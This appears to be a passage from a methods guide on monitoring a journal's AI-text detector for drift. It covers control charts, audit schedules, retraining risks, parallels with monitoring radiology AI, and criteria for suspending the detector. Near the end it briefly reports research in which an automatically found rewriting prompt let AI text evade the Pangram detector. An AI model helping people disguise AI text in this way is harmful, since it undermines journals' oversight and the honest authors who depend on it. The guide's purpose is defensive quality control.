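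A monthly chart suits the journal best. It would probably have raised an alarm two months before the quarterly count was ready, while a weekly chart would have had only about an even chance of raising one within four weeks. If nothing changes, a monthly chart gives a false alarm about once every 30 years.

These limits optimistically assume that the only variation is chance. Special issues and conference deadlines bring in different authors, so the base rate may also vary. If it typically varies by one percentage point from month to month, the limits widen from 8.4–11.5% to 6.7–13.2%, and a rise to 12% no longer triggers an alarm. The journal should therefore calculate its limits from a couple of years of its own monthly figures. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each value from known seasonal patterns and charting the difference between the actual and predicted values.

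A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better for detecting slow changes because it adds up small deviations. Each month, the journal subtracts the usual share from the actual share, divides the result by the standard deviation (0.52 percentage points here), subtracts 0.5 and adds what is left to a running total. The journal resets the total to zero if it goes negative and investigates if it passes 5. A second total tracks falls in the same way. If the share rises to 10.5%, the first total grows by about 0.56 a month and passes 5 in about nine months. The ordinary monthly chart would have only a 3% chance of raising an alarm each month, so it would take about three years on average to detect the rise.

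Neither chart can show changes that cancel each other out. If the base rate rose from 10% to 13% while sensitivity fell to 73%, the share flagged would still be 9.9%, but the journal would miss 351 AI abstracts a quarter instead of 50.

### The calendar

| When | What the journal does | What counts as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Charts the share flagged and estimates the base rate | A share outside the limits |
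| Every month | Scores the fixed mixture again | Any unexplained change in scores |
| When a major AI model comes out | Tests the detector on 200 abstracts by that model | 16 or more misses |
| When the vendor updates the detector | Scores the old human abstracts and the saved AI ones before switching | 23 or more false flags, or 16 or more misses for any one model |
| Every year | Tests the detector on 300 recent human abstracts | 5 or more flags |
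| Every year | Audits 100 flagged and 300 unflagged submissions | 5 or more AI abstracts among the unflagged ones |

If the detector's sensitivity is still 95%, the journal should find about two AI abstracts among 300 unflagged ones. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the journal should find about ten, and the rule in the last row has a 96% chance of detecting the drop.

New models come out too often for the journal to run the full test on each one. It can start with a quick test of 20 abstracts and save the full test for the models its authors are most likely to use.

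A yearly check of sensitivity would be too infrequent. Pangram detected GPT-5.4 poorly for roughly ten weeks, so a check on a random day of the year would have had about a one in five chance of falling within that period.

### Choosing what to change

Each kind of result calls for a different response.

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The share flagged has moved, but the detector performs as usual on every reference set | The base rate has changed | Correct the scores for the new base rate |
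| The detector flags more of the recent human abstracts | Human writing has drifted | Reset the threshold |
| The detector misses more AI abstracts | A new model writes differently | Stop relying on clean verdicts, and retrain the detector or ask the vendor to |
| Scores on the fixed mixture have changed | The vendor has updated the detector | Suspend the detector until it passes the update tests |

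If human writing has drifted in the example, the journal can raise the threshold until the false-positive rate is back at 0.5%. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, sensitivity then falls from 95% to about 84%. Precision returns to 95%, but the detector misses 164 AI abstracts a quarter instead of 50, and only retraining could recover them.

Retraining also has risks. Feng and colleagues note that an extensive update can adapt to more complicated changes but is more likely to fit noise in the data, and that simple updates often work well when new data arrive slowly. A model retrained only on recent data can also lose what it learned earlier, which they call "catastrophic forgetting". The journal should therefore keep testing the detector on abstracts written by older AI models, since some authors will still be using those models.

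### What medical guidance recommends

Hospitals have a similar problem with AI that reads scans. Five radiology societies recommend in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024) that hospitals re-evaluate their AI models at least once a year. They also warn that the benefits of a new version may not carry over to every hospital. The American College of Radiology tells practices to keep an inventory of their AI tools with version numbers, test each tool locally before using it, and watch for drift.

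In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. It also recommends that vendors and hospitals agree on how to share news of updates, which may require an unplanned check.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is for manufacturers that want advance approval for later changes to their AI. It recommends that they keep test data separate from training data, set the pass mark before testing, and compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Manufacturers shouldn't release a change that fails because of a problem with the change itself. A journal can't control what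 its vendor releases, but it can apply the same test before switching to a new version.

Practice falls well short of this advice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. They most often monitored AI by manually comparing its past results with radiologists' reports, and few used statistical methods. Chow and colleagues chose people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so typical hospitals may well do less.

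Nobody has established how often to check. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops for the US standards agency NIST, lists the best frequency among the open questions. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) was still asking what should trigger a closer evaluation of a medical AI tool and how users respond when performance declines.

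Yearly checks, tests of new versions, version records and separate test data are therefore established recommendations, but there is little evidence about how well they work. Control charts have a long record in manufacturing and hospital quality control. For AI in medicine, Feng and colleagues found very few evaluations of continuous monitoring, most of which used simulated data or a single private dataset. The other parts of the journal's routine are proposals: the supervised abstracts, the tests of new AI models, the fixed mixture, and all the sample sizes and warning levels.

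Text detection is also harder to monitor than radiology in one respect. A radiologist usually reads the same scan as the AI and writes a report, which gives the hospital a prompt but imperfect check on the AI. The journal has no similar check on its detector unless it pays for one.

### How the routine can go wrong

The most damaging mistake is to retrain a detector on its own flags. Suppose human writing has drifted, and the journal uses its 1,200 flagged abstracts as examples of AI writing and the rest as examples of human writing. People wrote about 21% of the "AI" examples, and those are the kind of human abstract the detector already gets wrong. The retrained detector will be more confident about the same mistakes, but it will look accurate if the journal tests it on labels produced in the same way. The warning sign is that measured accuracy improves while the detector flags more of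 the supervised abstracts.

Feng and colleagues describe the same feedback in predictive policing, where a program retrained on recorded crime can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Ren and colleagues' proposed retraining method avoids part of this problem because its AI examples come directly from AI models.

Auditing only flagged submissions hides a fall in sensitivity. If the sensitivity of this journal's detector fell to 70%, 94% of its flags would still be correct, but an audit of unflagged submissions would show that it was missing about 300 AI abstracts a quarter. Auditors shouldn't know which submissions the detector flagged. Feng and colleagues cite a precedent in which the people assessing patients for delirium, a diagnosis that involves judgment, could not see a model's predictions.

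An unannounced detector update usually causes a sudden jump in the share of texts flagged, whereas changes in writers' habits shift it gradually. Rerunning the detector on the fixed mixture confirms the update, because the texts are the same and only the detector can have changed.

An outdated control corpus is harder to notice, because the detector keeps performing well on it. In the example, the detector would still flag only 5 in 1,000 old abstracts but 28 in 1,000 recent ones. The journal should keep the old abstracts for comparing versions of the detector, but estimate the current false-positive rate from the recent ones.

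A journal can also easily mistake drift in human writing for a change in the base rate. Suppose it decides that the base rate has risen to 12.2% and lowers its threshold, believing that precision will stay at 95%. The true false-positive rate then rises from 2.8% to 3.3%, and precision falls from 79% to 76%. The journal gets about 1,260 flags the next quarter, so it would look as if AI use were still growing. The journal could discover its mistake from the supervised abstracts or from an audit that put the base rate at 10%.

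Acting on flags can distort the figures too. If the journal returns flagged submissions and the authors rewrite and resubmit them, many will pass the second time, and counting both versions will lower the share flagged. The journal should count only first submissions.

No recalibration schedule can keep up with authors who test their text against the detector before submitting. Ren and colleagues used an automated search to find a rewriting prompt that evades Pangram. Pangram caught 96% of the AI text they produced with an ordinary prompt but only 27% of the text they produced with the evasive one. Adding disguised abstracts to the AI reference set would give the journal a more realistic estimate of sensitivity, but the journal can't test new methods of disguise until after they appear.

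### What to publish with a figure

Readers can't judge a flag or an estimate of AI use without knowing how the detector performed on similar texts. For last quarter, the journal could publish the following:

| Item | The journal's entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Name, version, threshold and dates of use |
| What counts as AI-written | For example, a model wrote most of the abstract; language correction doesn't count |
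| False positives | 15 of 3,000 abstracts from before 2022; 2 of 300 recent supervised ones |
| Sensitivity | 190 of 200 abstracts by each of the AI models tested, with their names and the test date |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 190, with a plausible range of about 115 to 340 |
| Submissions flagged | 995 of 10,000 |
| Estimated base rate | 10%, with a range of roughly 9% to 11% |
| Precision at that base rate | 95% |

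The range for the likelihood ratio reflects only the sampling error in the 15 false positives, while the range for the base rate also allows for uncertainty about sensitivity.

A report that a single abstract was flagged should include everything down to the likelihood ratio. A report that estimates AI use should give both the uncorrected and corrected shares flagged. It should also state whether it counts abstracts or authors, and give the result of the latest audit if there was one.

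### When to stop using the detector

Before it begins, the journal should set the highest false-positive rate it will accept and the lowest sensitivity that makes the detector worth running. It should stop using the detector to question authors if no threshold meets both limits on recent human abstracts and abstracts by current AI models, or if it hasn't measured both rates for the detector's current version within the past year.

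Suppose the journal requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% and a sensitivity of at least 70%. In the example of drift, a higher threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 0.5% with a sensitivity of 84%, so the journal can keep using the detector. If human writing drifted so far that the old threshold flagged 10% of human abstracts, getting back to 0.5% would cut sensitivity to about 64%, which is below the limit. Allowing a false-positive rate of 1% would raise sensitivity to 73%, just enough to keep using the detector, but further drift would soon bring it below 70%.

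A fall in the base rate can also make flags too unreliable to act on, even if the detector hasn't changed. With this journal's error rates, most flags are wrong once the base rate is below about 0.5%. The journal should then stop acting on flags unless it can confirm them independently.

The five radiology societies also suggest dealing with low base rates by running a tool only where its target is more common. For example, a hospital could check only inpatients' X-rays for collapsed lungs. A journal could similarly check only submissions in the subjects where AI use is highest, but honest authors in those subjects would then face all the false accusations.

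A detector that is no longer good enough to judge individuals may still be useful for estimating the base rate. With a sensitivity of 64% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the correction for errors still works well if both rates are up to date.

The radiology societies also advise hospitals to decide in advance whom to notify when a model fails, and how to work while they investigate. The journal should name someone who can suspend the detector without waiting for an editorial meeting. Until a new version passes the tests, editors would handle submissions without scores and pause any open case in which a flag was the only evidence against the author.
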